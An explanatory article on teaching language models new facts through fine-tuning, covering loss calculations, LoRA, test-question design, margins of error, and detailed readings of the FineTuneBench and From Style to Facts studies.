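# Updating a language model's facts by fine-tuning, and how accuracy holds up on rephrased questions

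## How fine-tuning is used to update facts, and how success is tested

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It predicts using its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning changes those weights by training the finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. Developers often use it to give a model a tone, a format or a narrow skill, and some also use it to teach facts, such as a company's staff list or a revised medical guideline. Fine-tuned models often repeat the answers from their training examples almost perfectly, but fail when someone words the question differently or needs the fact for another purpose.

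Language models need updates because their knowledge "is static and does not update with time" after training ends, as Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) write in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. The date at which a model's training data stop is called its knowledge cutoff. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company released that model on September 1, 2026 with a cutoff of June 2026, and will not retire it before September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than a year out of date.

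A developer can supply the missing facts by changing the model's weights or by putting the text into the prompt. OpenAI's *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022) compares the two methods and demonstrates the second on the 2024 Summer Olympics. When asked about the medals, GPT-4o replied that its training data ended in October 2023. After a Wikipedia article on the Games was pasted into the prompt, it answered correctly from the medal table. Retrieval automates the pasting and leaves the weights unchanged. In the version that Ovadia and colleagues describe, a separate model turns each document and the incoming question into lists of numbers, and the program adds the documents whose numbers best match the question's to the prompt.

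OpenAI's guide recommends putting facts in the prompt rather than fine-tuning a model on them. According to the guide, fine-tuning suits "specialized tasks or styles, and is less reliable for factual recall". It compares fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away, and putting text in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage in April 2023 and credited it to Ted Sanders of OpenAI. OpenAI has since archived the guide with a warning that it may be outdated, but the advice became widely accepted. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) calls it conventional wisdom. That paper and most of the experiments in this field test whether it is true.

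### Supervised fine-tuning on a single fact

A new fact is one for which the model had no answer, such as an invented ferry time of 45 minutes from Tarnmouth to Selk Island. A replaced fact contradicts an answer the model already gives. The 45 minutes would be a replaced fact if the model had already answered "60 minutes" from an old timetable.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer writes the fact as a prompt and a desired answer:

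- Prompt: How long does the ferry from Tarnmouth to Selk Island take?
- Answer: 45 minutes

A company's fine-tuning service trains one of its closed models on a file of such pairs for a fee. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the manual for a service the company is winding down, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty.

The training program feeds the prompt to the model and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired answer. From these it computes the loss, a number that is large when the model finds the answer unlikely. In the usual form, which O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, also use, only the answer tokens count:

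loss = −ln p("45" | prompt) − ln p("minutes" | prompt, "45")

Suppose the untrained model gives "45" a probability of 0.02 and, after "45", gives "minutes" a probability of 0.90. The loss is 3.91 + 0.11, or about 4.02. The program then works out, for every weight it may change, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

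An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The sample job in OpenAI's manual runs for ten epochs. After enough epochs, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.999, and the loss about 0.011.

At that point training has almost stopped. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. For "45", the slope was −0.98 at the start and is now −0.01, so the training signal to the weights is about a hundred times weaker. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) also note that once the model's output matches the trained answer, the loss becomes too small to drive further change inside the model.

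That loss includes the probability of "45" after one particular prompt, but not after any other wording, such as "How many minutes is the crossing to Selk Island?" Many different settings of the weights bring the loss down to 0.011. Some of them tie "45 minutes" to the ferry and the island however the question is worded, while others tie it to the exact string of words in the prompt. Because the loss is the same for both, which kind training produces depends on the original model, the training data and the procedure. A capable model already processes two paraphrases in similar ways, so a change that raises the answer's probability after one will often raise it after the other, although the training does not require this.

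In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give the example that a model may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly but fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" *The Future of Facts* (2026), in a review of earlier work, notes that fine-tuning on "A is B" also does not teach a model "B is A". In the ferry example, the model would then fail to answer "Which island is 45 minutes from Tarnmouth by ferry?"

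*User as Engram* (2026), a paper on giving models a memory of individual users, includes a small example of how much an answer can depend on the question's wording. The paper covers direct edits to a model's parameters, not SFT, but the same problem occurs in both. After an edit at one wording, the model ranked the right answer first on half of twenty rewordings of four facts. The rewordings that worked tended to end in the same words as the original. Editing at all five wordings of each fact raised the score to 100%, but the test questions were then wordings already used for the edits.

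### LoRA and continued pretraining

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, the setting in O'Neill and colleagues' main runs, B and A together hold 131,072, under 1% as many. After training, the developer can add BA into W, so the model takes no more computation to run than before.

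The case for LoRA is that small datasets do not need large updates. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* says it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to represent a megabit or gigabit of training data. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that a well-configured LoRA run can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. LoRA uses the same loss as full fine-tuning, so it does not solve the problem of wording.

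In continued pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict every next token in ordinary documents, such as the ferry company's brochure, instead of using question-and-answer pairs. The learning rate is usually much lower than in the original training, to limit forgetting. Ovadia and colleagues chose this method because models pick up most of their knowledge through pretraining, and they doubted that SFT on instructions adds much. The boundary between continued pretraining and fine-tuning depends partly on the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues confine their study to datasets of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, which they regard as the common use of fine-tuning, and expect different trends with much larger datasets. Results at one scale may therefore not carry over to the other.

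### The test questions

Ovadia and colleagues offer a working definition of knowledge: a model knows a fact if it can answer questions about it accurately and consistently, and can tell true statements about it from false ones. No single question tests that, so researchers use several kinds. For the ferry they might look like this:

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | How long does the ferry from Tarnmouth to Selk Island take? | 45 minutes |
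| Rephrased | If I board at Tarnmouth, after how many minutes does the ferry reach Selk Island? | 45 |
| Derived | The ferry leaves Tarnmouth at 9:00. Can a passenger be on Selk Island by 9:30? | No |
| Multi-hop | How long is the ferry trip from Tarnmouth to the island where the painter Nora Velling was born? | 45 minutes |
| Control | How long does the ferry from Dover to Calais take? | About 90 minutes, as before |

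The multi-hop question is meant for a model that the developer has also trained on a second fact, that Velling was born on Selk Island. The model has to combine the two facts to answer it.

Derived questions, which require a model to apply a fact rather than recite it, are often the ones that matter in practice. In *FineTuneBench*, a test of commercial fine-tuning services, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) trained models on the new minimum age for a narcolepsy drug, which had dropped from 18 to 6. They then described a seven-year-old patient and asked whether the drug was an option. Many derived questions have yes-or-no answers, and random guessing gets about half of those right, so a score of 55% means little without the same model's score before fine-tuning.

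Dai and colleagues use two kinds of multi-hop question. In a chaining question, the model must find a middle link that the question leaves out. For example, the model is trained on two separate facts, that a certain protein is found in the embryo and that a certain drug targets that protein, and is then asked which drug targets proteins found in the embryo. In an intersection question, the model must find what two things share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. The model has often already learned to give that answer for each drug separately, so repeating a trained answer can be enough. A high score on intersection questions is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than the same score on chaining questions.

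Control questions check whether fine-tuning has damaged the model's other answers or abilities. For example, a model that now says "45 minutes" about every ferry would pass the tests in the first two rows of the table, but it would fail a control question about a different ferry. FineTuneBench includes a stricter control, which repeats a trained question about a news event but moves the date into the future, so the model should decline to answer. Other controls measure general ability. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found that standard fine-tuning on new facts lowered scores for instruction-following, reasoning and coding by 35 points on average.

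O'Neill and colleagues provide two reference points for interpreting these scores. The original model answered 4% of their questions correctly without the fact and 91% with the fact in the prompt. It missed the other 9% even when given the fact, so a fine-tuned model's failure on those questions is not evidence against the fine-tuning.

### The measures

Trained-question accuracy, M, is the share of questions the model answers correctly when they are worded exactly as in training. FineTuneBench calls this memorization. Rephrased accuracy, R, is the share it answers correctly when the wording changes but the meaning and the answer do not. The main figure reported is usually the gap, M − R, but it can mislead on its own because a model that learned nothing has a gap of zero. It also helps to know how often the model answers a rephrased question correctly when it got the trained version right.

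Suppose a developer trains a model on 50 facts and asks one trained and one rephrased question about each.

| | Rephrased: right | Rephrased: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: right | 29 | 19 | 48 |
| Trained: wrong | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Here M is 48/50, or 96%, and R is 30/50, or 60%, a gap of 36 points. The surviving share is 29/48, or about 60%. Papers often report only M and R. R/M is then a fair estimate of the surviving share (62.5% here), though it is slightly too high whenever the model gets some facts right only in the new wording.

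Fifty questions are not many. For a share p measured on n independent questions, the approximate 95% margin is

1.96 · sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.60 and n = 50, the margin is 0.136, so the true R could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. With 1,000 questions, the margin would be 3 points. FineTuneBench drew samples of 50 question pairs for its news, medical and coding tests, so a ten-point difference between two models on those tests may be noise. For the twenty rewordings in *User as Engram*, the margin is 22 points.

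The formula gives a margin of zero when a model scores 100%, which is clearly too small. It also treats every question as independent, even when several are about the same ferry. O'Neill and colleagues deal with this by bootstrapping over facts, which means they redraw the set of facts at random many times, with repeats allowed, and measure how much the score varies. When they compare two training conditions, they use the same redrawn facts for both, so that an unusually hard fact lowers both scores.

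### Who marks the answers

Testing a model's answers requires a rule for deciding whether, for example, "three quarters of an hour" matches "45 minutes". Allen-Zhu and Li required an exact match and didn't accept synonyms, which is workable when the answers are dates and company names from synthetic biographies. When answers can be worded more freely, exact matching rejects many correct ones. Wu and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o whether each answer matched the correct one. They found that this missed far fewer correct responses than string matching, which failed, for example, when the model gave the right answer and then kept repeating it.

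A grading model makes errors of its own, which can bias the results. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a true accuracy of 96% becomes 96.2%, while a true accuracy of 10% becomes 14.5%. Lenient errors therefore raise low scores most and make the gap between M and R look smaller than it is. A model that does several jobs may also miss its own mistakes. In FineTuneBench's news test, GPT-4o wrote the questions, rephrased them and marked the answers, and was also one of the models tested. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade the answers and Claude Sonnet 5 confirm the grades, which is better, although Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the facts and the questions.

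Scores can depend more on the grading rule than on who or what does the grading. O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer twice. Strict grading required the conclusion that the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the relevant fact. One of their invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and one question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The answer "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes the lenient test but fails the strict one because it doesn't say whether the vessel would stay solid. For models trained on repeated statements of the same fact, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points above the strict score.

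## FineTuneBench's test of five commercial models

In November 2024, Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and James Zou of Stanford University published FineTuneBench, a test of whether companies' fine-tuning services can teach a model facts. Until then, the examples that OpenAI and Google gave customers had mostly covered formatting and structured output, with no systematic measurement of fact learning. FineTuneBench tested three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two Google models (Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash). The results are for these models, which both companies have since replaced with much stronger ones.

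### The four datasets

Two of the datasets contain new facts and two contain replaced facts. The Latest News set comes from about 2,000 Associated Press articles published in September 2024, after the training data of all five models ended. GPT-4o wrote a question and a short answer about something newly reported in each article, then checked that the question made sense without the article. Wu and colleagues removed every question that GPT-4o could already answer and drew 50 at random from the remaining 277.

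GPT-4o also rewrote each news question in very different words. For example, a question about how many strikeouts the pitcher Kumar Rocker achieved in his Texas Rangers debut became one about how many batters he struck out in his first game for the team. The names and the date stay the same. A separate date-change version, used as a control, only moves the year into the future.

For the Fictional People set, a script generated 25 people with names made of random letters, such as Falekefud Rabajevu, and gave each a random weight, height, age, occupation, favorite color and city. No model could have seen these 150 facts before. Each fact has a rephrased question and two derived questions. One, which the paper calls secondary, is a yes-or-no question such as "Is Falekefud Rabajevu over 150 pounds?" The other is a comparison such as "Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?", which is multi-hop because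 the model needs both people's weights.

For the medical set, Wu and colleagues collected 125 real changes to clinical guidelines from a *New England Journal of Medicine* update service and from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. For each change, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a direct question and a vignette, a short description of a patient whose care depends on the new rule. The researchers discarded questions to which a model already gave the updated answer, then drew 50 from the rest.

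The code set uses Scikit-Learn, a Python library for machine learning. Claude wrote a question about a class or function in each of 200 files, then made up a new name for that class or function. For example, `LogisticRegressionCV` became `CrossValidatedLogisticRegression`. Wu and colleagues kept the questions for which a model knew the real name, and again drew 50. The test questions ask for a line of code that uses the class or function. The paper's results table labels them "rephrased", but they are derived questions, because the model has to use the new name in code rather than just state it.

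The published collection has 625 training questions and 1,075 test questions, but the experiments used 300 training questions and 650 test questions per model. Only the Fictional People set was used in full.

### The training setup

Each training example had a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) to answer succinctly, followed by one question and its answer. Each fact therefore appeared in only one wording. Wu and colleagues set the batch size to 1, so the weights changed after every example, and left the learning rate and other settings at the companies' defaults. They trained for 1, 10, 20 and 30 epochs on new facts, and for 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 epochs on replaced facts. Thirty epochs on 50 news questions come to 1,500 weight updates.

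That is much more repetition than OpenAI advises. Its *Fine-tuning best practices* tells customers to start with the default number of epochs and then raise or lower it by one or two. In small trials, Wu and colleagues also varied the batch size and learning rate, and accuracy either stayed the same or fell slightly. They found that models did best with 50 to 150 facts to learn.

Google's service lets a customer choose an "adapter size", which suggests a method like LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose whether it uses such a method. A difference between GPT-4o and Gemini in this test may therefore come from the models or from the way each company fine-tunes them.

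### Scores by model

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Each entry is the best score from any of the epochs Wu and colleagues tested.

| Dataset and question | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: trained | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 6 |
| News: rephrased | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| News: date change | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
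| People: trained | 100 | 99 | 91 | 4 | 5 |
| People: rephrased | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| People: yes-or-no, before → after | 38 → 45 | 63 → 54 | 57 → 61 | 54 → 58 | 61 → 59 |
| People: comparison, before → after | 37 → 30 | 35 → 29 | 34 → 39 | 36 → 31 | 35 → 33 |
| Code: trained | 100 | 100 | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Code: writing code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical: trained | 96 | 60 | 72 | 16 | 26 |
| Medical: vignette | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |

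The OpenAI models learned to repeat almost all the answers except some of the medical ones, while the Gemini models learned to repeat almost none. The OpenAI models differed most on the rephrased questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by only 2 points on the news questions and 11 on the questions about fictional people, while GPT-4o's fell by 44 and 72.

The usual margin formula relies on the central limit theorem, a result about averages of large samples, and it is too optimistic for tests of only 50 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets for which they knew the model's true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose formula is

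[p + z²/2n ± z · sqrt(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

GPT-4o mini answered 49 of the 50 rephrased news questions correctly, which gives a confidence interval of about 90% to just under 100%. The interval is 52% to 78% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 42% to 69% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini's lead is therefore real, but the order of the other two is uncertain. A score of 50 out of 50 gives an interval of 93% to 100%.

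The Fictional People set has 150 questions, so its intervals are narrower: 83% to 93% for GPT-4o mini, 28% to 43% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 14% to 26% for GPT-4o. The true margins are probably somewhat wider, because there are six questions about each person.

Reporting the best epoch raises the scores. If a model's true accuracy were 50% after each of four training lengths, and each score came from 50 questions with independent errors, the best of the four scores would average about 57%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the researchers asked the same questions each time and the errors will have overlapped. Because the effect raises scores, it cannot explain why they are low.

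Wu and colleagues infer from GPT-4o mini's success that smaller models memorize new information more easily through fine-tuning. The table supports this only weakly. All three OpenAI models memorized the news answers perfectly, and GPT-4o mini differed from the other two in that it could still give them when the question changed. The default training settings may also have suited it better than they suited GPT-4o.

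### What the headline averages combine

The paper's abstract gives an "average generalization accuracy" of 37% for new facts and 19% for replaced facts. The results table reproduces both numbers if one averages the five models on each dataset, then averages the two datasets. It also allows the same calculation for each company:

| Average accuracy (%) | All five models | Three OpenAI models | Two Gemini models |
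|---|---|---|---|
| News, rephrased | 44.0 | 73.3 | 0.0 |
| People, rephrased | 29.2 | 47.7 | 1.5 |
| **New facts** | **36.6** | **60.5** | **0.8** |
| Code, writing code | 6.4 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical, vignettes | 31.6 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| **Replaced facts** | **19.0** | **25.0** | **10.0** |

The 37% average combines two different failures. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo learned answers but often could not give them when the wording changed. The Gemini models never learned the answers, so their near-zero scores don't show how rewording affects accuracy. The models that did learn averaged about 60%, with scores ranging from 19% to 98%.

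The headline number for new facts also leaves out the date-change, yes-or-no and comparison questions, on which every model did badly, so it overstates how well fine-tuning taught facts that a model can use. The same number understates how well accuracy held up when questions were rephrased.

In the Fictional People set, the Gemini models mostly replied that there was no known person of that name, even after training. Wu and colleagues suggest that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome earlier training that had taught the models to refuse such questions. Zhao and colleagues did teach facts to the same Gemini 1.5 family with question-and-answer pairs, so the failure was not inherent to the models. They used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact, while FineTuneBench used one short pair.

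The paper's text and its results table disagree on some of the Gemini scores. In the text, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 22% of the medical vignettes correctly, but in the table Pro has 16% and Flash has 22%. The table is probably right, because Wu and colleagues give Pro an average of 5% across the four main tests in the README of the project's code repository, which fits a vignette score of 16%. A score of 22% would have raised the average to 6.5%. There are two smaller mismatches. The best Gemini score on trained new facts is 5% in the text and 6% in the table. The Gemini models fail every coding test question according to the text, but in the table Pro answered one out of 50 correctly.

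### The news questions and the date change

The rephrased news test changed the prompts as well as the wording of the questions. In training, the system prompt told the model that it was a news expert and that "the answer MUST be only a short phrase or a single word". The question appeared between the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". For the rephrased test, Wu and colleagues removed the labels and used a different system prompt, which asked the model to answer from what it knew about the world.

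One of the paper's examples shows how the new setup may have affected the answers. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees Fahrenheit. When the question changed, it replied in a full sentence and gave the temperature as 93 degrees. In training it had always produced the number immediately, but here it had to write many other words first. The 44 points that GPT-4o lost on the news questions measure the combined effect of new wording, a new instruction and a new format. A fairer test of wording would have changed only the question. However, real users vary all three, and GPT-4o mini still answered almost perfectly when all three changed.

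Every model did badly on the date-change test, and none declined to answer more than 10% of the time. When asked about the same first pitch on September 8, 2025, which was still in the future, GPT-4o again answered "103 degrees". Wu and colleagues conclude that the models overfitted, meaning that they had tied the answer to the general form of the question, regardless of the date.

The Gemini scores suggest that overfitting to the trained answers is not the only cause of the low scores on date-change questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 2% on them, even though it had not memorized a single news answer. The system prompt required a short phrase, and a model that follows it may guess where it would otherwise decline to answer. The training data also encouraged guessing, because none of the 50 news examples showed a refusal. OpenAI warns customers about the opposite problem, in which too many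 refusals in the training set produce a model that refuses too often.

Before training, GPT-4o answered "Unavailable" to the original question about the first pitch, so fine-tuning changed its behavior on that question. But Wu and colleagues give no date-change scores for the models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the training and how much from the prompt. Including some questions with no known answer in the training set would show whether the models can learn to check the date.

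### Yes-or-no questions and comparisons

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 89% of reworded questions about the details of fictional people. On yes-or-no questions that required it to apply those details, it scored 45%, compared with 38% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-4o answered "189" to the trained question about Zihipel's weight in pounds, but "No" when asked whether Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds.

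The rise from 38% to 45% was the largest improvement of any model on the derived questions, but it is within the margin of error. For two scores near 50% on 150 questions each, the 95% margin on the difference is about 11 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 4 points on the same questions, although it had learned only 4% of the facts. On the comparison questions, GPT-4o rose from 34% to 39% and the other four models fell. FineTuneBench reports in its text that no model improved on the comparison questions. That is a fair reading of a 5-point change, but it does not exactly match the paper's table.

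The comparison scores are all between 29% and 39%, which is strangely low, since random guessing would score 50% if "yes" and "no" were each correct half the time. The models must often have declined to answer or given one answer too often. A change in how often they did either would change the score without changing the facts stored in the model, which may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the yes-or-no questions fell 9 points.

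Noise and habits do not account for the main result, because a model that could use the facts it had learned would have scored far above 45%. But the test required the model to use those facts without first writing them out. All the training answers were brief, and the sample replies to the derived questions are just "Yes" or "No". A model might have done better by first writing "Zihipel weighs 189 pounds" and then comparing the numbers, at least in the case of GPT-4o mini, which could usually recall the weight.

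GPT-4o answered only 19% of the reworded questions about these people correctly. In the paper's example, it gives Zihipel's weight as 126 pounds instead of 189. The wrong answer matches the weight of Falekefud Rabajevu, the person in the paper's sample profile. This may be a coincidence, or GPT-4o may have learned the weights without learning whose they were. The example also prints the same wording for the trained question and the "rephrased" one. This is probably a copying mistake, because elsewhere the paper gives the trained question as "How many pounds does Falekefud Rabajevu weigh?"

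### Replaced facts in code and medicine

Apart from the date-change test, the OpenAI models scored lowest on the code set. They gave almost all the new names when asked, but used them in only 6% to 18% of the coding answers. In one example, GPT-4o was trained on the renaming of the function `chi2` to `chi_squared`. When asked to write a line of code with the most up-to-date function, it wrote `chi2_stat`, which is neither the old name nor the new one.

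Wu and colleagues argue that replacing a fact is harder than adding one, because the model has to override the old fact and apply the change everywhere it appears. After a function is renamed, for instance, the model must use the new name consistently and still write working code. They think the medical updates were easier because a model can often already produce several possible recommendations for a patient, and training only has to shift the choice among them. The new function names were not among the answers a model was likely to give before training.

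A vaccine guideline example in FineTuneBench fits the idea that old knowledge persists. The recommended age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, rose from 60 to 75 for adults with no other conditions. GPT-4o learned to answer "75 years", but when given the case of a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine on the grounds that adults of 60 and over should have it.

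Wu and colleagues tested new facts mainly with reworded questions and replaced facts with derived ones, so the scores don't establish that replaced facts are harder. When they used derived questions for new facts, in the Fictional People set, the models showed no clear improvement. The scores on the trained questions are easier to compare, and they are mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned only 60% of the medical answers but all of the new function names, even though the researchers had made sure that it knew the old names.

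The code questions also penalize a sensible response. Scikit-Learn never made these changes, so a model that ignores the training and writes `LogisticRegressionCV` produces code that runs but is marked wrong. Some questions ask for the most up-to-date function, but the logistic regression example asks only for a line of Scikit-Learn code. A developer whose library really had changed would want the new name, though. The 6% to 18% is a fair measure of how often the models used the new names in code, but not necessarily of how well they had learned them.

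For the medical vignettes, the paper gives no scores from before fine-tuning. The University of Cambridge's *Finetuning an OpenAI model*, a teaching notebook, fills part of this gap. It repeats the experiment with GPT-4o mini on all 125 guideline changes, in a job from January 2025 that ran for five epochs and took about 15 minutes. The results were:

| GPT-4o mini, 125 guideline changes | Before | After 3 epochs | After 4 epochs | After 5 epochs |
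|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions | 31% | 87% | 94% | 94% |
| Vignettes | 36% | 63% | 62% | 66% |

The 30-point rise on the vignettes is well outside the margin of error and is the best evidence from these datasets that a fine-tuned model can apply a fact, not just repeat it. Training doesn't account for all of the 54% that GPT-4o mini scored in the original study, since the model would have got some of the vignettes right without it. Its score before training was probably below 36%, because Wu and colleagues had removed the questions that it could already answer.

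The notebook's method is looser than the original because GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, with the updated advice provided. But the same grader scored the answers before and after training, so its leniency should affect the measured gain less than the scores themselves. The model still made mistakes that would matter in a clinic. For example, it said a diabetic patient due for knee surgery should keep taking empagliflozin up to the day of surgery, but the updated advice was to stop three to four days before.

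One answer in the notebook also raises a doubt about whether every medical fact replaced an older one. The new guideline sets a cutoff of 34 on a questionnaire about physical fitness before surgery. Doctors had previously relied on their own judgment, so a question like this had no established answer to replace. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini gave the cutoff as 16, which matches neither the new guideline nor the old practice. Wu and colleagues checked only that a model did not already follow the new guideline, not that it knew the old one.

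Because of the same filter, Gemini 1.5 Flash had previously got all of the trained medical questions wrong. After training, it answered 26% of them correctly. It may have learned a few, but a model that is unsure of an answer can also get it wrong once and right the next time. Wu and colleagues also reported the best of five training lengths, which could have raised the score further. They describe the 22% score on vignettes as weak generalization, but it could reflect none.

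### Training longer and training in other formats

The OpenAI models memorized the training questions within 10 to 20 epochs. Their accuracy on the changed questions rose more slowly and kept rising up to 30 epochs, after their accuracy on the training questions had stopped improving. The Gemini models did not improve with more epochs.

The loss calculation may explain why training could still help at that stage. A model gets a question right as soon as the correct answer outranks the alternatives, which can happen when its probability is only 0.5. The training signal for the answer token is then still about half as strong as at the start, so the weights keep changing. Accuracy on the training questions is therefore a poor guide to when to stop, because a developer who checks only that would see no reason to go beyond 10 or 20 epochs and would miss the later gains.

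Wu and colleagues also tried three other training formats on the news facts, using only the OpenAI models. In the masking format, the prompt was a sentence with a gap, such as "Raymond will count [MASK] against the salary cap through 2032", and the answer was the missing words, "$8.075 million". In the completion format, the system prompt was an instruction to learn a piece of information, and the answer was the whole sentence. The third format was the same but with a blank system prompt.

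None of them did better than direct questions and answers. Masking was the best of the three:

| Average of the OpenAI models (%) | Direct questions | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 100 | 40 |
| Rephrased question | 73 | 25 |
| Date change | 6.7 | 4.7 |

Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the poor generalization does not come from their choice of training format. That is true of the four formats they tried, but the comparison is not quite even. A model trained with masking had never seen the original question, which was therefore already a change of wording and format, so its 40% is closer to a test of generalization than of memory. All four formats also gave the model only one statement of each fact, so the experiment could not show whether more varied statements would help.

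### The limits that Wu and colleagues state

FineTuneBench lists three limits. It covers only two companies, chosen because their services were the most accessible at the time. It uses default settings except for batch size and number of epochs, as a typical customer would, but this may understate what the services could achieve. It also does not measure how much each changed question differs from the original, although the researchers expect this to affect accuracy.

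That third limit makes the datasets hard to compare. A rephrased question about Kumar Rocker's debut keeps every name and date from the trained version. The RSV vignette gives a patient's age but not the threshold, and the coding questions ask for a line of Python. Detailed results would let other researchers sort the questions by difficulty or check which facts each model still got right when the wording changed, but a version of the README from Wu and colleagues lists the models' responses as "coming soon".

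## About 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Gemini 1.5

FineTuneBench mostly gave a model one short question and answer for each fact, so it could not show how much the results depended on the training data. In *From Style to Facts*, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash hundreds of times, varying the format of the training text, the kind of fact and the number of facts.

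### Teaching a tone and teaching the news

Zhao and colleagues began by changing the model's tone, which fine-tuning does well. A language model rewrote 1,500 short chatbot exchanges in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic. For each tone, the researchers trained three copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro with LoRA for 40 epochs, each on 500 to 700 of the exchanges. They then gave ten models, one per tone, the same new prompt, and asked another model to match the ten replies to the ten tones. It matched 96.3% of the replies correctly, and it got all ten right 94.7% of the time.

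The contrasting experiment used the same model, method and number of epochs, but the training data was the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. Gemini 1.5's original training data ended in November 2023. The test questions asked for details from the articles, such as the heat index in Iba, in the Philippines, on April 28, 2024 (53 °C). The fine-tuned models answered 11% of the questions correctly.

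The two scores have different chance baselines. Matching ten replies to ten tones at random gets one right on average, or 10% (the paper's figure of 30% is too high), while a model that guesses at a heat index will almost never be right. The amount of repetition also differed, since every exchange in a tone dataset demonstrated the tone, while the 30,000-character article containing the heat index may mention it only once.

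Zhao and colleagues list four differences that might explain the gap: how much the model has to learn, what kind of information it is, the format of the training text, and how closely the test resembles the training. They estimate that a tone amounts to about 5 bits of information, while the articles contain hundreds of separate facts. Their main study varies each of these factors separately.

### The grid of experiments

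| What varied | Values |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or about 4,000 |
| Type of fact | Numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject of the facts | A real entity, a fictional one, or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training format | Question-and-answer pairs, the same pairs inside longer conversations, role-play, Wikipedia-style articles, or reasoning problems |
| Test format | A direct question, a casually worded question, role-play, filling a blank in an article, finishing a cut-off article, or a reasoning problem |

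The figure of about 4,000 experiments counts tests, not training runs. Zhao and colleagues combined five training formats, three types of fact and two kinds of entity, with ten repetitions of each combination, to make 300 datasets of 20 facts. Personas add only 30 more because they were trained only through role-play, and larger datasets bring the total to about 350. The researchers fine-tuned both Gemini models on most of these datasets, producing nearly 700 models, and tested each in six ways.

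The researchers invented all the facts, even those about real entities. They took the real entities from short Wikipedia entries on subjects such as people, companies and plants, because an invented detail about a famous subject might contradict something the model already knew. The results therefore apply to adding new facts, not to replacing existing ones.

The researchers wrote the facts in contradictory pairs. For example, Gotthard Dietrich, a fictional football referee, issued either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career, and worked in either 14 or 15 countries. For each dataset, they picked one fact from each pair at random, so a model could not work out the right answer from what sounded plausible.

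They also kept the training text at about 10,000 characters per fact in every format. For 20 facts, that came to about 777 question-and-answer pairs, 340 reasoning problems or 100 articles. Finally, they kept a test question only if a model with the facts in its prompt answered it correctly in all five attempts. About 99% of the questions passed, so hardly any of the fine-tuned models' failures can be due to impossible questions.

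Each combination of format, fact type and entity has ten models, each tested on 20 questions, for a total of 200. The 95% margin of error would be at most 7 points if the questions were independent, but it is somewhat larger because each model's questions all concern the same entity. Seven points is about half the margin for FineTuneBench's 50-question tests. The larger datasets had only one training run each, so their results are less certain.

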